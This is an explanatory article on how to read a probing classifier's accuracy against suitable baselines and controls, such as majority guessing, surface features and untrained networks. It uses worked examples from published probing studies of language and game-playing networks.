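# How to interpret a probing classifier's accuracy: baselines, controls and upper limits

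## What a probing score measures, and why 87.8 alone says little

A probing classifier, or probe, is a small model that predicts some property of an input from a neural network's internal activations. Researchers train the probe and leave the network unchanged. The property may be grammatical, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, or harder to define, such as whether a statement is true. If the probe predicts the property accurately, researchers usually take this as a sign that the network has learned information about it.

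Probing goes back at least to 2015, when Arne Köhn and, separately, Abhijeet Gupta and colleagues trained classifiers on word vectors to see what information the vectors contained. Probes are now among the most widely used tools for analysing what networks represent, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how AI models work internally.

A probing experiment usually produces a single number, an accuracy. In *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, Belinkov (2021) imagines an experiment that gives 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low, and what we should compare it to. Researchers have proposed many reference points. These measure different things, so the same score can look excellent compared with one and poor compared with another.

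### How a probing experiment works

A neural network computes its output in stages called layers. Each layer takes a vector (a list of numbers) from the layer below and turns it into a new one. The numbers in the new vector are the layer's activations, and the vector for a particular word or sentence is the layer's representation of it.

Older probing studies often mention LSTMs, ELMo and BERT. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads a text one word at a time and keeps a running summary. ELMo, from 2018, is a language model built from LSTMs that gives the same word a different vector in each sentence. BERT, which Google researchers released later that year, is a transformer, which processes all the words of a text together. It learned by filling in hidden words. Today's chat models are also transformers, but they learn mainly by predicting the next piece of text. Probing works in nearly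 the same way on all of these models.

In *What you can cram into a single vector*, Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) used probing to test, among other things, whether a translation network represents tense. They trained an LSTM to translate English into French on about two million sentence pairs, then froze its weights. They ran 100,000 English sentences from a corpus of books through the frozen network and stored one vector for each. An automatic parser had labelled each sentence "past" or "present" according to its main verb, and the researchers trained a classifier to predict this label from the vector. They then tested the classifier on 10,000 held-out sentences, because a classifier can score well on its training examples just by memorising them. They also made sure that no main-verb form appeared in both the training and test sets, so the classifier could not succeed by remembering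 that "walked" is past.

It got 87.8 per cent of the test sentences right, or about 8,780 of them. That happens to be the figure in Belinkov's question.

The probe here was a logistic regression, which is a linear probe. For each label, it multiplies each number in the representation by a learned weight and adds up the results, then it predicts the label with the highest total. In symbols, it computes softmax(Wh + b), where h is the representation, W and b are the learned weights and constants, and softmax turns the totals into probabilities. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) probe adds one or more layers before the final one, for instance softmax(W₂ relu(W₁h)), where relu replaces negative numbers with zero. The extra layers let the probe learn patterns that a weighted sum can't capture, such as a label that applies only when two of the numbers have the same sign.

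Many of the studies probe for part of speech instead of tense. The classifier assigns each word in a sentence a grammatical category, and the categories can be quite fine. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) uses 45 tags for English, with separate ones for singular and plural nouns. Studies of current language models often probe for less clearly defined properties, such as whether a statement is true. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which Lennart Bürger and colleagues fed true and false statements to Llama-3-8B. After some preprocessing, a linear classifier on the activations of layer 12 distinguished the two with 94 per cent accuracy.

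### The four things a score depends on

Belinkov writes the result of a probing experiment as

PERF(g, f, D_O, D_P)

where PERF is some measure of performance, typically accuracy. The network under study is f, which maps an input x to an output y. D_O is the "original" dataset, the one on which f learned its own task. The representation of x at layer l is f_l(x). The probe g maps f_l(x) to a property z, and D_P is the probing dataset, a collection of inputs paired with the right value of z, on which the researcher trains and tests the probe.

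In the tense experiment g is the logistic regression, f the LSTM, D_O the English–French sentence pairs and D_P the sentences with their tense labels. Conneau and colleagues ran enough variations that one can swap the parts one at a time:

| Part replaced | In the original experiment | Replacement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 87.8 |
| Probe, g | Logistic regression | MLP | 89.5 |
| Network, f | Sentence vector takes the largest value across words | Sentence vector is the LSTM's final state | 86.0 |
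| Network's training data, D_O | English–French translation | English–German translation | 89.1 |
| Probing dataset, D_P | Tense, 2 labels | Depth of the sentence's grammatical tree, 8 labels | 45.7 |

Swapping the probe, the network or its training data changes the score by less than two points here, but the effect can be much larger. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to predict, from ELMo's representations, which word each word in a sentence grammatically depends on. The simplest probe they tried got 89.0 per cent, and an MLP with two hidden layers got 93.9 per cent. Both used the same representations, so the 4.9-point difference comes from the probe rather than from ELMo.

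The network's design can matter even more. In *What do Neural Machine Translation Models Learn about Morphology?*, Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues (2017) probed Arabic-to-English translation networks for part of speech. Accuracy was 80.31 per cent when the network treated each word as a unit and 93.66 per cent when it built its word vectors from characters. The amount of training data can also affect the score. In *Evaluating Layers of Representation in Neural Machine Translation*, Belinkov, Màrquez and colleagues (2018) cut the data for an English-to-Arabic network from two million sentences to 200,000, and tagging accuracy from its top layer fell from 92.1 to 88.7 per cent.

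The last row of the table is a slightly unfair comparison, since replacing tense with tree depth changes the property as well as the examples. But the choice of examples matters even when the property stays the same. The word-based Arabic network scored 80.31 on text tagged by hand and 89.62 on transcripts of talks labelled by an automatic tagger. Two people could therefore report part-of-speech accuracies for the same network that differ by nine points.

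Researchers do not always include all four parts. *Do We Really Need GNNs with Explicit Structural Modeling?* (2025) gives much the same definition as Belinkov's but leaves out D_O, which is easy to do when working with a single downloaded model. Without D_O, it is harder to see that a score applies to one trained network and gives little information about what the same architecture would have learned from other data.

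### Three experiments that all score 87.8

Even with all four parts written down, the score is hard to interpret. Suppose a probing dataset has two labels, each applying to half of the examples. Random guessing makes about 50 mistakes per hundred examples. A probe that scores 87.8 makes about 12, and most readers would call that a decent score.

If there are still two labels but one of them applies to 90 per cent of the examples, always giving the common label scores 90 without looking at the representation. A probe that scores 87.8 does worse than that, but it may still have found real information about the labels. In a test set of 900 common and 100 rare examples, a probe could reach 87.8 by getting 798 of the common ones and 80 of the rare ones right. It would then catch four fifths of the rare examples and raise a false alarm on about one in nine of the others. A useless probe could reach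 the same score by getting 878 common examples right and no rare ones.

Finally, suppose there are 45 labels, as in English part-of-speech tagging. Blind guessing gets about 2 per cent, and 87.8 is far above what always guessing the most frequent tag would get, even if that tag covers 15 per cent of the words. But a list of words with their usual tags would also do very well without using the network, because most English words nearly always take the same tag ("the", for example, is always a determiner).

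In one table, Belinkov, Màrquez and colleagues report an accuracy of 87.8 for two related tasks. One is part-of-speech tagging from the lowest level of an English-to-Russian network, and the other is semantic tagging, which uses 66 finer categories of meaning, from the first layer of an English-to-French network. Giving each word its most frequent tag scores 91.95 on the part-of-speech data and 82.00 on the semantic data. The same 87.8 is therefore a poor result for part-of-speech tagging, about 4 points below this baseline, and a good one for semantic tagging, about 6 points above it.

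### What people take a high score to show

The choice of comparison also depends on what the researcher wants to conclude. Belinkov observes that papers take good probing performance as a sign of the "quality" of a representation, or of the readability, extractability or usability of the information in it, often without defining these words. *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting whether a model has seen benchmark questions during training, summarizes his review as saying that probe accuracy is meaningful only relative to a declared control. I would add that the control has to match the claim, and researchers use probe accuracy to support at least four different claims.

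The weakest claim is that the property can be predicted from the representation. To support it, a probe has to beat the accuracy achievable without the representation, starting with the majority baseline, the accuracy of always giving the most frequent label. The tense probe easily beats that baseline, with 87.8 against 50.0. But this establishes little, because even the raw text of a sentence "encodes" its tense in this sense. Hewitt and Liang point out that if a representation preserves everything in the input, a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from it.

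So researchers usually mean something stronger, that the property is easy to read out. Conneau and colleagues trained one LSTM to reproduce its own input sentence, which seems to require keeping the words. Yet a probe that had to say which of 1,000 words a sentence contained was right only 17.5 per cent of the time, compared with 58.3 per cent for the English–French network. They tentatively suggest that the information is there in a complex form that the probe cannot easily read. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a property is absent. To show that a property is easy to read out, researchers have to test how much accuracy survives when the probe is simpler, or how well the same probe does on arbitrary labels that it can only memorise. The gap between the probe's accuracy on the real labels and its accuracy on the arbitrary ones is its selectivity.

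A different claim is that training put the information there, which is what "the network has learned about tense" would ordinarily mean. Testing this claim requires a comparison with the same architecture before its weights are trained. Conneau and colleagues ran that comparison for tense, and the untrained LSTM scored 88.7, slightly more than the trained one's 87.8. The 87.8 is therefore no reason to credit the translation training. The untrained LSTM's input word vectors had been trained earlier on other text, so its score does not show that tense information can arise without any training.

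The most ambitious claim is that the network uses the property to produce its output. Comparing probing scores cannot establish this, because the probe is a separate model whose predictions are not fed into the network. Testing the claim requires changing the representation and checking whether the network then behaves differently. Keller and Eisenmann conclude from the truth experiment that Llama-3-8B determines in its early to middle layers whether a statement is true, and that wrong answers can arise later. They may be right, but 94 per cent accuracy shows only that a linear classifier can separate the statements at layer 12. It does not show whether the later layers use the same information.

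*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) distinguishes some of these claims. The researchers trained a probe to identify prompts labelled "derail" from the activations of a 70-billion-parameter language model. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on each label, which is 0.5 for guessing however rare one label is. It rose from 0.63 at layer 0 to a peak of 0.866, and from layer 16 onward it beat all 200 runs with shuffled labels, which is good evidence that the property is predictable. An identical probe trained on a one-billion-parameter model that had never produced the responses in question still reached 0.72, because the derail prompts are more ambiguous and any competent model represents that. About three fifths of the large model's margin over guessing was therefore available from a model without the behaviour. The researchers concede that the remaining 14 points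 could partly reflect a larger model representing the same prompt in more detail. To test whether the information drives the responses, they then altered the representation directly.

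## Baselines that do without the network: label frequencies and simple input features

Some baselines use none of the neural network, or only its first step. They use the labels alone, or the labels and simple features of the input, such as its length or the words in it. If such a baseline scores as well as a probe, the probe's accuracy is no evidence that the network has computed anything about the property being probed.

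### Guessing from the labels alone

Uniform chance is 1/k, the average accuracy of picking one of k labels at random with equal probability, however common each label is. The majority baseline is the most frequent label's share of the data. The two are equal when all labels are equally common. Otherwise the majority baseline is higher.

With two labels split 90 to 10, as in the earlier example, guessing uniformly at random is 50% accurate, guessing each label as often as it occurs is 82% accurate (0.9² + 0.1²), and always guessing the more common label is 90% accurate. A probe with 87.8% accuracy beats the first two baselines but does 2.2 points worse than the third. A paper that compared the probe only with uniform guessing would report a gain of 37.8 points.

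Real probing datasets can be nearly as lopsided. Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, examined 17 datasets from earlier probing studies. One of them asks whether two phrases, such as "Barack Obama" and "he", refer to the same thing. The right answer is "no" for 78.33 per cent of the test items, so a probe with an accuracy of 87.8 per cent would be only 9.5 points better than answering "no" every time.

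### Metrics that allow for unequal labels

Accuracy also fails to separate the two probes from that example, which both scored 87.8 on 900 common and 100 rare examples. The useful one got 798 common and 80 rare examples right, the useless one 878 and none. Other metrics do separate them:

| | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful probe | 87.8 | 84.3 | 74.8 |
| Useless probe | 87.8 | 48.8 | 46.8 |
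| Always the common label | 90.0 | 50.0 | 47.4 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the labels' recalls, where a label's recall is the share of its examples that the probe classifies correctly. A probe that guesses the same label every time has a recall of 1 for that label and 0 for the others, so with k labels its balanced accuracy is always 1/k.

F1 also accounts for false positives. A label's precision, P, is the fraction of the probe's predictions of that label that are correct. F1 combines precision with recall, R, as 2PR/(P + R), which is high only if both are high. The useful probe correctly labels 80 of the 100 rare examples, a recall of 0.80, but it also gives the rare label to 102 common examples. Its precision is therefore 80/182, or 0.44, and its F1 is 0.57. Macro F1 is the unweighted average of all the labels' F1 scores.

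Unlike its balanced accuracy, the F1 score of a constant guess depends on the label frequencies. A classifier that always predicts a label covering a share p of the data has precision p and recall 1 on that label, so its F1 for that label is 2p/(1 + p), or about 0.95 when p = 0.9. Its failure on the other labels is visible only in the F1 averaged over labels.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) investigated whether a neural network that plays Sokoban plans ahead. Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets on a small grid. The network had learned by trial and error over 250 million moves, without an explicit model of the game. For every square, the researchers trained a linear probe to predict whether the player would step onto it again before the end of the game and, if so, from which direction.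 The five possible labels were UP, DOWN, LEFT, RIGHT and NEVER. Their baseline was a linear probe on the raw description of the board, which lists what stands on each square.

For the label NEVER, a probe on the network's third layer had an F1 of 0.99 and the baseline had 0.93. On these figures the activations seem to add little. But the published precision and recall figures imply that NEVER is correct for about 80 per cent of squares, so answering NEVER everywhere would give an F1 of about 0.89. The directions tell the probe and the baseline apart much better:

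| | F1 for NEVER | F1 for each direction | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always NEVER | 0.89 | 0 | 0.18 |
| Probe on the board | 0.93 | 0.33–0.35 | 0.46 |
| Probe on layer 3 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

Bush and colleagues chose macro F1 over accuracy because of this imbalance. Measured by accuracy, the three rows would have fallen in a narrower range, from about 80 to 96 per cent, with the board baseline at roughly 84.

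A third metric, the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), uses a probe's scores instead of its predicted labels. Most probes compute a score for each example and label the example positive if the score is above some cut-off. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking gives 1, and a constant score gives 0.5 whatever the share of positives.

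A probe with a perfect AUROC can still misclassify examples. Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, trained probes to distinguish true from false answers in three language models with seven to eight billion parameters. On simple statements about topics such as capitals and chemical symbols, the linear probe for Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 1.00 but an accuracy of only 93.3 per cent. The probe's scores ranked the statements almost perfectly, but the standard cut-off of 0.5 was not at the point that best separated true from false.

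AUROC and balanced accuracy are also poor guides to how many alarms are false when positives are rare. The useful probe in the first table raises a false alarm on 11.3 per cent of examples with the common label. If the rare label covered 1 per cent of the data instead of 10, the probe's balanced accuracy and AUROC would stay the same, but in 1,000 examples it would raise about 112 false alarms and 8 correct ones.

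With a suitable metric, we therefore know what a constant guess scores, but not how well a classifier could do using obvious features of the input. Such a classifier often scores much higher than a constant guess.

### Words and their usual labels

For properties of single words, such as part of speech, the natural baseline is a lookup table that gives each word its most frequent label in the probing dataset's training data. Words that aren't in the table get the most frequent label overall. This baseline ignores the rest of the sentence. In "The Met is closing soon", an example from Ray Choudhury and Kalra, "Met" is the name of a museum, but a table that ignores capital letters and lists "met" as a verb would mislabel it. A probe that labels it correctly may be using information that the network took from the neighbouring words.

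The share of test items that a classifier can get right by recalling labels varies widely between datasets. Ray Choudhury and Kalra measured this share by checking which test items could be labelled correctly from the same word or phrase in the training data. It was 97.11 per cent for part-of-speech tagging on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of hand-analysed text, and 86.87 per cent for a dataset on recognising names, but only 3.35 per cent for one on classifying the relation between two nouns. An accuracy of 87.8 per cent would therefore be unimpressive on the Penn Treebank, but recalled labels could hardly explain it on the noun-relation dataset.

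To check whether probes actually rely on recalled labels, the researchers removed the items that recall can solve and tested the same probes on the rest. On a dataset for dividing sentences into phrases, where recall solves 89.89 per cent of the items, a linear probe on BERT lost 12 per cent of its original accuracy. On the noun-relation dataset it lost about 2 per cent. Part of the loss may occur because the remaining items are harder, but the loss gives some idea of how much the removed items contribute to accuracy on the full dataset.

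A probe can also beat the lookup table for a reason unrelated to context. Static word vectors place similar words close together, so a probe that has learned to label "walked" and "talked" as past-tense verbs may well get "stalked" right even if that word never occurred in its training data, which the table can't do. Researchers therefore often use a probe on static word vectors as a second baseline, and Belinkov lists several studies that do. This baseline captures similarities between words but has no access to the rest of the sentence, so beating it is better evidence than beating the table that the representation carries information from context.

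It is still not conclusive, because static vectors usually come from a different model, with different training text and often fewer dimensions. A network's own embedding layer is a closer match. This is the first step of a language model, where it replaces each word or piece of a word with a learned vector before later layers combine them. A probe on these vectors benefits from everything that training put into the network's vocabulary, and a gain at a later layer must come from what the layers in between computed. (Subtracting one score from the other gives only a rough measure of that gain. In a refinement called conditional probing, researchers give the probe both sets of vectors at once.)

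Researchers can easily make this baseline too weak by accident. Many studies of current models represent a whole text by the activations at its last token, which in a transformer may carry information from all the words before it. At the embedding layer, however, the last token's vector represents only that token, perhaps a full stop, and its position. A probe on this vector will score near chance on most tasks, so the later layers will look impressive by comparison whatever they compute. Averaging the embeddings of all the tokens gives a much fairer baseline.

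### Simple features on ten sentence tasks

In 2018, Conneau and colleagues used several of these baselines side by side in a study of LSTM and convolutional networks that turn a sentence into a single vector. The tense experiment was one of ten tasks, which all used the same number of sentences, each 5 to 28 words long.

In two of the tasks, the probe predicts a surface property of the sentence, either which of six ranges its length falls into or which of 1,000 mid-frequency words it contains. Three tasks are about syntax. The probe has to detect whether someone has swapped two adjacent words ("What you are doing out there?"), give the depth of the sentence's grammatical tree, or identify the sequence of its main phrases from 20 options. The other five depend more on meaning. In three of these, the probe predicts the tense of the main verb, the number (singular or plural) of its subject,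 or the number of its object. In the last two, it has to detect whether a random noun or verb has replaced the original one, or whether two joined clauses are in their original order.

In the table below, "Length" is a linear classifier that receives only the number of words. "Word counts" is a naive Bayes classifier, which adds up the evidence from each word separately, ignoring word order and giving more weight to words that are rare in the collection. "Averaged vectors" is a probe on the mean of the static vectors of all the words in the sentence. The LSTM received the same vectors as input, so the difference between this column and the LSTM columns comes from what the LSTM does with them. The LSTM columns show the network with random weights and after training on English–French translation. All three vector-based columns use an MLP probe, which is why the tense figure is 89.5 rather than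 87.8.

| Task | Majority | Length | Word counts | Averaged vectors | Untrained LSTM | Trained LSTM | Human estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | 20.0 | 100 | 22.7 | 66.6 | 73.3 | 80.1 | 100 |
| Word content | 0.5 | 0.2 | 97.8 | 91.6 | 88.8 | 58.3 | 100 |
| Swapped words | 50.0 | 50.6 | 49.5 | 50.8 | 70.6 | 73.7 | 98.0 |
| Tree depth | 17.9 | 18.1 | 24.1 | 37.1 | 46.2 | 51.7 | 84.0 |
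| Main phrases | 5.0 | 9.3 | 41.9 | 68.1 | 71.8 | 81.9 | 84.0 |
| Tense | 50.0 | 56.5 | 77.7 | 89.1 | 89.2 | 89.5 | 85.0 |
| Subject number | 50.0 | 50.3 | 68.9 | 82.1 | 85.8 | 90.3 | 88.0 |
| Object number | 50.0 | 50.1 | 64.0 | 79.8 | 81.9 | 89.1 | 86.5 |
| Replaced word | 50.0 | 50.2 | 38.0 | 54.2 | 73.3 | 73.2 | 81.2 |
| Clause order | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.5 | 54.8 | 68.3 | 75.4 | 85.0 |

Conneau and colleagues describe all the datasets as balanced, but their majority baselines suggest that this is only approximately true. The baseline is 20.0% for length and 17.9% for tree depth, whereas six equally common length ranges would give 16.7% and eight equally common tree depths would give 12.5%. Computing the majority baseline is therefore safer than inferring it from the number of labels.

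The length column shows whether sentence length gives a task an unintended shortcut. Long sentences usually have deeper trees, so the researchers chose the tree-depth sentences to break this link. Length scores only 18.1 there, almost the same as the majority baseline. For tense, length alone scores 56.5, a small effect that most people would not have thought to check for. Sentences in one tense must tend to be longer.

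The tense row shows most clearly why the majority baseline alone is a poor reference. The trained network scores 39.5 points above it, but word counts account for 27.7 of those points, even though the training and test sets share no main-verb forms. Word counts work because sentences tend to use one tense, and the words that the classifier associated most strongly with the past were other past-tense verbs, such as "sensed" and "lied". Averaged vectors reach 89.1, only 0.4 points below the trained network, because static vectors encode tense and their average reflects the most common tense in the sentence.

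The paper also reports that in 95.2 per cent of the test sentences, the main verb's tense is the most common tense in the sentence, which makes the tense score hard to interpret. A program that only counted the verbs in each tense could get more than 95 per cent right without finding the main verb. No neural network in the table comes near that, so a network could reach any of these tense scores without being able to tell the main clause from the others.

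The number tasks look better for the network. Guessing the most common number among the sentence's nouns gives the subject's number in only 75.9 per cent of test sentences, while the trained LSTM scores 90.3. Averaged vectors score 82.1, so they must carry other cues as well. The LSTM's gain of about 8 points over them probably has to do with sentence structure. For the object's number, the gain is about 9 points.

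On the swapped-word task, averaged word vectors can only score at chance, because an average is the same in any word order. The trained network's 73.7 therefore shows that its vector contains some information about word order. It is less clear how much the translation training contributes, since the untrained network scores 70.6. A classifier that counts pairs of adjacent words reaches 63.8 by spotting unusual pairs.

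On the word content task, the baseline beats the trained network, which is the reverse of the usual result. A classifier that uses word counts scores 97.8, while the network scores 58.3. The comparison shows that the network lost information about the words, or at least made it harder to read, when it turned them into a sentence vector.

The word-count score of 38.0 for replaced words is 12 points below chance, which bad luck can't explain with two equally common labels and 10,000 test sentences. The likely cause is that no word is used as a replacement in both the training and test sets. A word that the classifier had learned to associate with tampering would then tend to appear in the test set only in its normal place, so the classifier would be wrong more often than right. A baseline below chance can indicate that the training and test sets differ systematically, and the cause is worth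 finding before subtracting the baseline from other scores.

The human estimates come from three procedures. The surface tasks are assigned 100, on the assumption that a patient person could always find the answer. For the swapped-word, replaced-word and clause-order tasks, crowd workers judged 1,000 sentences per task. For the remaining five, an automatic parser supplied the labels, and one author checked 200 sentences per task to see how often the parser was right. The 85.0 for tense is therefore an estimate of the accuracy of the parser's labels, give or take about five points, which is why a simple average of word vectors can score above the "human" figure.

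### A baseline made from everything on the surface

For the properties researchers study in current language models, there is often no obvious feature to test, such as length or verb endings. *Excess Separability* (August 2026) therefore combines many surface features in one classifier.

Researchers can test whether a benchmark's questions were in a model's training data by training a probe on the model's activations to separate suspect items from reference items that were supposedly not in that data. But the probe can use any difference between the two sets. If the suspect items are older news and the reference items are recent news, it can separate them by topic, even if the model has memorised neither.

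The surface classifier has four groups of features:

- the average of the model's own token embeddings, before any layer has combined them
- the frequencies of short character sequences, three to five characters long
- simple counts and ratios, such as the number of tokens, the share of digits and the average word length
- how predictable the text is to a separate language model that cannot have memorised the items

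The last group is the hardest baseline to beat, because it contains the statistics that other methods use to detect memorisation. The separate model has not trained on the items, so any success it has must come from differences between the two sets' texts. The classifier is the same kind as the probe on the activations and uses the same training/test split.

The paper applied this to two small open models from the Pythia family, with 160 and 410 million parameters. On WikiMIA, a widely used benchmark that separates texts by date, the surface classifier had a balanced accuracy of 0.855 to 0.856. That leaves little for memorisation to explain, and the paper draws no conclusion from this benchmark. When the two sets came from the training and validation parts of the same corpus, the Pile, the surface classifier scored between 0.490 and 0.521, at chance level. The test on the models' activations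 found no sign of memorisation on those sets.

*Excess Separability* also describes an earlier study in which Liu and colleagues probed activations for the same purpose. On WikiMIA they reported an AUROC of 69.8 (where 50 is chance), compared with 65.5 for the best competing method. On data not split by date, their probe scored only 54.0 and 51.9. The 69.8 isn't directly comparable with the 0.855, because the metrics differ and Liu and colleagues trained their probe on a fine-tuned copy of the model. But a four-point lead over other detectors is weak evidence of memorisation on a benchmark where surface features work so well.

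The cleanest test used a 1.4-billion-parameter model whose developers had deliberately added a random half of a benchmark's test file to its training data, repeated 7 times in one version and 50 times in another. Because the split was random, the surface classifier was again close to chance, at 0.508 to 0.515. One of four tests on the activations initially looked significant (p = 0.0075), unexpectedly for the version with fewer repetitions. After accounting for uncertainty in the paper's correction for surface differences, p rose to 0.0745. The result is specific to these models and linear probes, but it fits a pattern in which positive findings come from datasets that surface features can separate.

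### How a weak baseline makes a probe look better

Each point of accuracy a baseline loses adds a point to the probe's margin over it. The margin is informative when the baseline is weak because it lacks something the task requires, but not when the weakness comes from how the baseline was built.

Adding features to a baseline can weaken it. *Excess Separability* simulated data in which the model had memorised nothing and varied the number of surface features while keeping the number of items fixed. The surface classifier's balanced accuracy fell from 0.652 with 96 features to 0.570 with 1,200, because there were too many weights to estimate from the available items. A test for whether the probe beat the baseline, which should have given a false positive 5 per cent of the time, did so 3 per cent of the time with 96 features and 98.8 per cent of the time with 1,200.

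For that reason, the paper reports the margin over the surface classifier but does not use it to decide whether a model has memorised anything. Instead, it tests how the probe's accuracy changes from layer to layer. If A_l is the accuracy at layer l and B is the baseline, the test multiplies each margin A_l − B by a weight w_l and sums the results. The weights sum to zero, so B cancels. The test therefore shows whether the probe's advantage over the surface features has a particular shape across the layers, but not whether the probe beats them. Differences in surface features can also produce such a shape, which is why the paper needed the further correction.

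Withholding information that the probe has also weakens a baseline. Aiersilan compared probes with methods that ask a model the same question several times and measure how much its answers vary. Across four datasets, the probes had AUROCs between 0.904 and 1.000, while none of the sampling methods exceeded 0.541. However, the datasets pair a true and a false answer to the same prompt, and the sampling methods receive only the prompt, not the answer being judged, so they could hardly do better than chance. Aiersilan attributes their scores to this set-up rather than to the methods.

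The gap therefore doesn't show that the probes found a representation of truth. A classifier given the text of the same answers would be a more useful comparison, but none of the study's four detection methods is one. The results of one method do suggest that simple cues are available. On the HaluEval-QA dataset, Aiersilan measured how widely the model's first layer spreads its attention at the end of the answer, and this single number had an AUROC between 0.866 and 0.941. Aiersilan attributes this to attention concentrating on the relevant words when the supplied background text supports the answer. But attention also tends to spread more widely over longer texts. A word count would take minutes to test and might work nearly as well if the false answers are generally longer than the true ones.

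The Sokoban baseline is weak for a more defensible reason. It receives only the contents of a single square or a three-by-three patch, so it has no information about the rest of the board. The network's activations at a square can include that information, because its layers repeatedly pass information between neighbouring squares. With a single square, the baseline's macro F1 is 0.23, and it never predicts UP, DOWN or LEFT. Adding the neighbouring squares doubles this to 0.46, while the probe on the third layer rises only from 0.85 to 0.90. Bush and colleagues take this as evidence that the network stores its prediction for each square at the corresponding position.

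That seems right, but the large margin only shows that the activations at a square contain information about the player's future path that a linear probe can't get from the immediate surroundings. It doesn't show that this information is a plan, because the information could in principle be a simpler summary of the whole board, such as the direction of the nearest box, from which the future path is fairly easy to guess.

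A stronger baseline, such as a small neural network that reads the entire board, could rule out some of these simpler summaries. But the player's moves depend on the board, so a powerful enough baseline could learn to predict them by solving the puzzle itself. If it then matched the probe, that would be no reason to think that the Sokoban network doesn't plan.

Bush and colleagues therefore tested their interpretation by changing the activations. They built levels with a short and a long route to the boxes, then tried to steer the player away from the short route by adding the probe's weight vectors for particular labels to the activations at certain squares. When they did this in the third layer, the player solved the level by the long route 98.8 per cent of the time, compared with 27.8 per cent when they added random vectors of similar size.

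## The same network with untrained weights

The baselines in the previous section leave out most or all of the network, so they cannot show whether training it made a difference. To test this, researchers train the same kind of probe on the activations of an untrained network, which has the same architecture but random values for some or all of its weights. If the probe does as well on the untrained network as on the trained one, its accuracy is no evidence that the network learned anything about the property during training.

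This baseline can be very high. In Conneau and colleagues' experiments, a probe for tense did slightly better on the untrained LSTM than on the trained one. Knowing why a probe can extract information from an untrained network helps in interpreting such results.

### Why random layers keep information

An untrained network's activations still carry information about the input. The weights are random but stay fixed after the initial draw, so the same input always produces the same activations, and different inputs almost always produce different ones.

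Suppose a representation consists of two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and a layer with random weights outputs a = 3x₁ + x₂ and b = x₁ − 2x₂. Then (2a + b)/7 equals x₁. A linear probe can learn that combination, so it can predict from a and b anything it could predict from x₁. The same is true of larger layers. If h is the input and W is a square matrix of random numbers, W almost certainly has an inverse. A linear probe with weights (Wᵀ)⁻¹w on Wh then makes the same predictions as one with weights w on h.

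Real layers also apply functions such as ReLU, which lose some information. But each vector has hundreds of numbers, and most of the information lost from one is usually still present in the others. A bigger obstacle is the limited number of examples the probe has for finding the right weights, which random mixing can make harder to find.

The architecture helps too. An LSTM has gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much of the running summary it keeps at each word and how much of the new word it adds. If the random weights are small, all the gates are close to 0.5, so the network keeps roughly half of its summary at each step and adds a scrambled version of the new word. The vector at each position therefore contains the current word, a weaker trace of the previous word and a still weaker trace of the one before that.

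Transformers have skip connections, which add the input of each block of layers to its output, so the input gets through even if the block computes nothing useful. *Shortcomings of Top Down Randomization Based Sanity Checks* (2023) names skip connections as one reason why attribution methods, which estimate how much each part of an input contributed to the output, can give similar results before and after researchers randomise a network. The same mechanism affects probes.

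A probe on an untrained LSTM is essentially a form of reservoir computing, in which engineers leave a random recurrent network unchanged and train only a classifier that reads its activations. Engineers have long used this method for speech recognition and time-series prediction.

Random layers may even add structure to their input. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) considers two explanations for the result in its title, both involving superposition, in which a vector holds more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap. Random layers may preserve superposition already present in the input, or they may amplify or create it. The paper's toy models make both explanations plausible but do not settle which is right.

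### How an untrained LSTM tags 93.8 per cent of words correctly

The best-known demonstration is *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax Than Translation Does*, by Zhang and Bowman (2018). They trained LSTMs on several tasks, including translation, language modelling (predicting the next word) and autoencoding (reproducing the input sentence), using text from the same sources. Their bidirectional language model used one LSTM to read each sentence forwards and another to read it backwards, then joined the two vectors for each word. For comparison, they included an LSTM whose weights, including its word vectors, were random numbers between −0.1 and 0.1.

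They used an MLP with one hidden layer to probe all of these for two kinds of label on about 50,000 sentences of news text. One was part of speech, with 45 tags. The other was the CCG supertag, which describes how a word combines with its neighbours. For instance, a transitive verb's supertag specifies a subject to its left and an object to its right. There are 1,327 supertags, so this task depends more on context.

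Zhang and Bowman also varied how many of the labelled sentences the probe trained on. The table compares the untrained LSTM with a bidirectional language model trained on one million sentences, using the better layer of each. "Usual tag" is the lookup table from the previous section.

| Task | Labels used | Usual tag | Untrained LSTM | Trained language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 100% | 89.9 | 93.8 | 96.4 |
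| | 10% | 88.6 | 90.6 | 95.5 |
| | 1% | 81.8 | 74.5 | 93.8 |
| CCG supertag | 100% | 71.6 | 85.4 | 92.5 |
| | 10% | 68.3 | 77.0 | 89.4 |
| | 1% | 62.3 | 62.0 | 82.8 |

With all the labels, the trained model beats the lookup table by 6.5 points on part of speech, and the untrained LSTM accounts for 3.9 of those points. On supertags, it accounts for 13.8 of the 20.9 points. Someone who compared the trained model only with the lookup table would credit training with more than twice the improvement it contributed.

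When the probe is fitted on only 1 per cent of the labels, part-of-speech accuracy falls by less than 3 points for the trained model and by more than 19 for the untrained LSTM, which then scores below the lookup table.

Zhang and Bowman argue that a probe on the untrained LSTM memorises which tag goes with which combination of words. It can do this, given enough examples, because the vector for each word contains traces of the neighbouring words. With only a few hundred labelled sentences, most of the combinations in the test set are new to it. Similar words have unrelated vectors in an untrained network, so the probe has to learn each word separately. Training the LSTM reduces this problem by giving similar words similar vectors.

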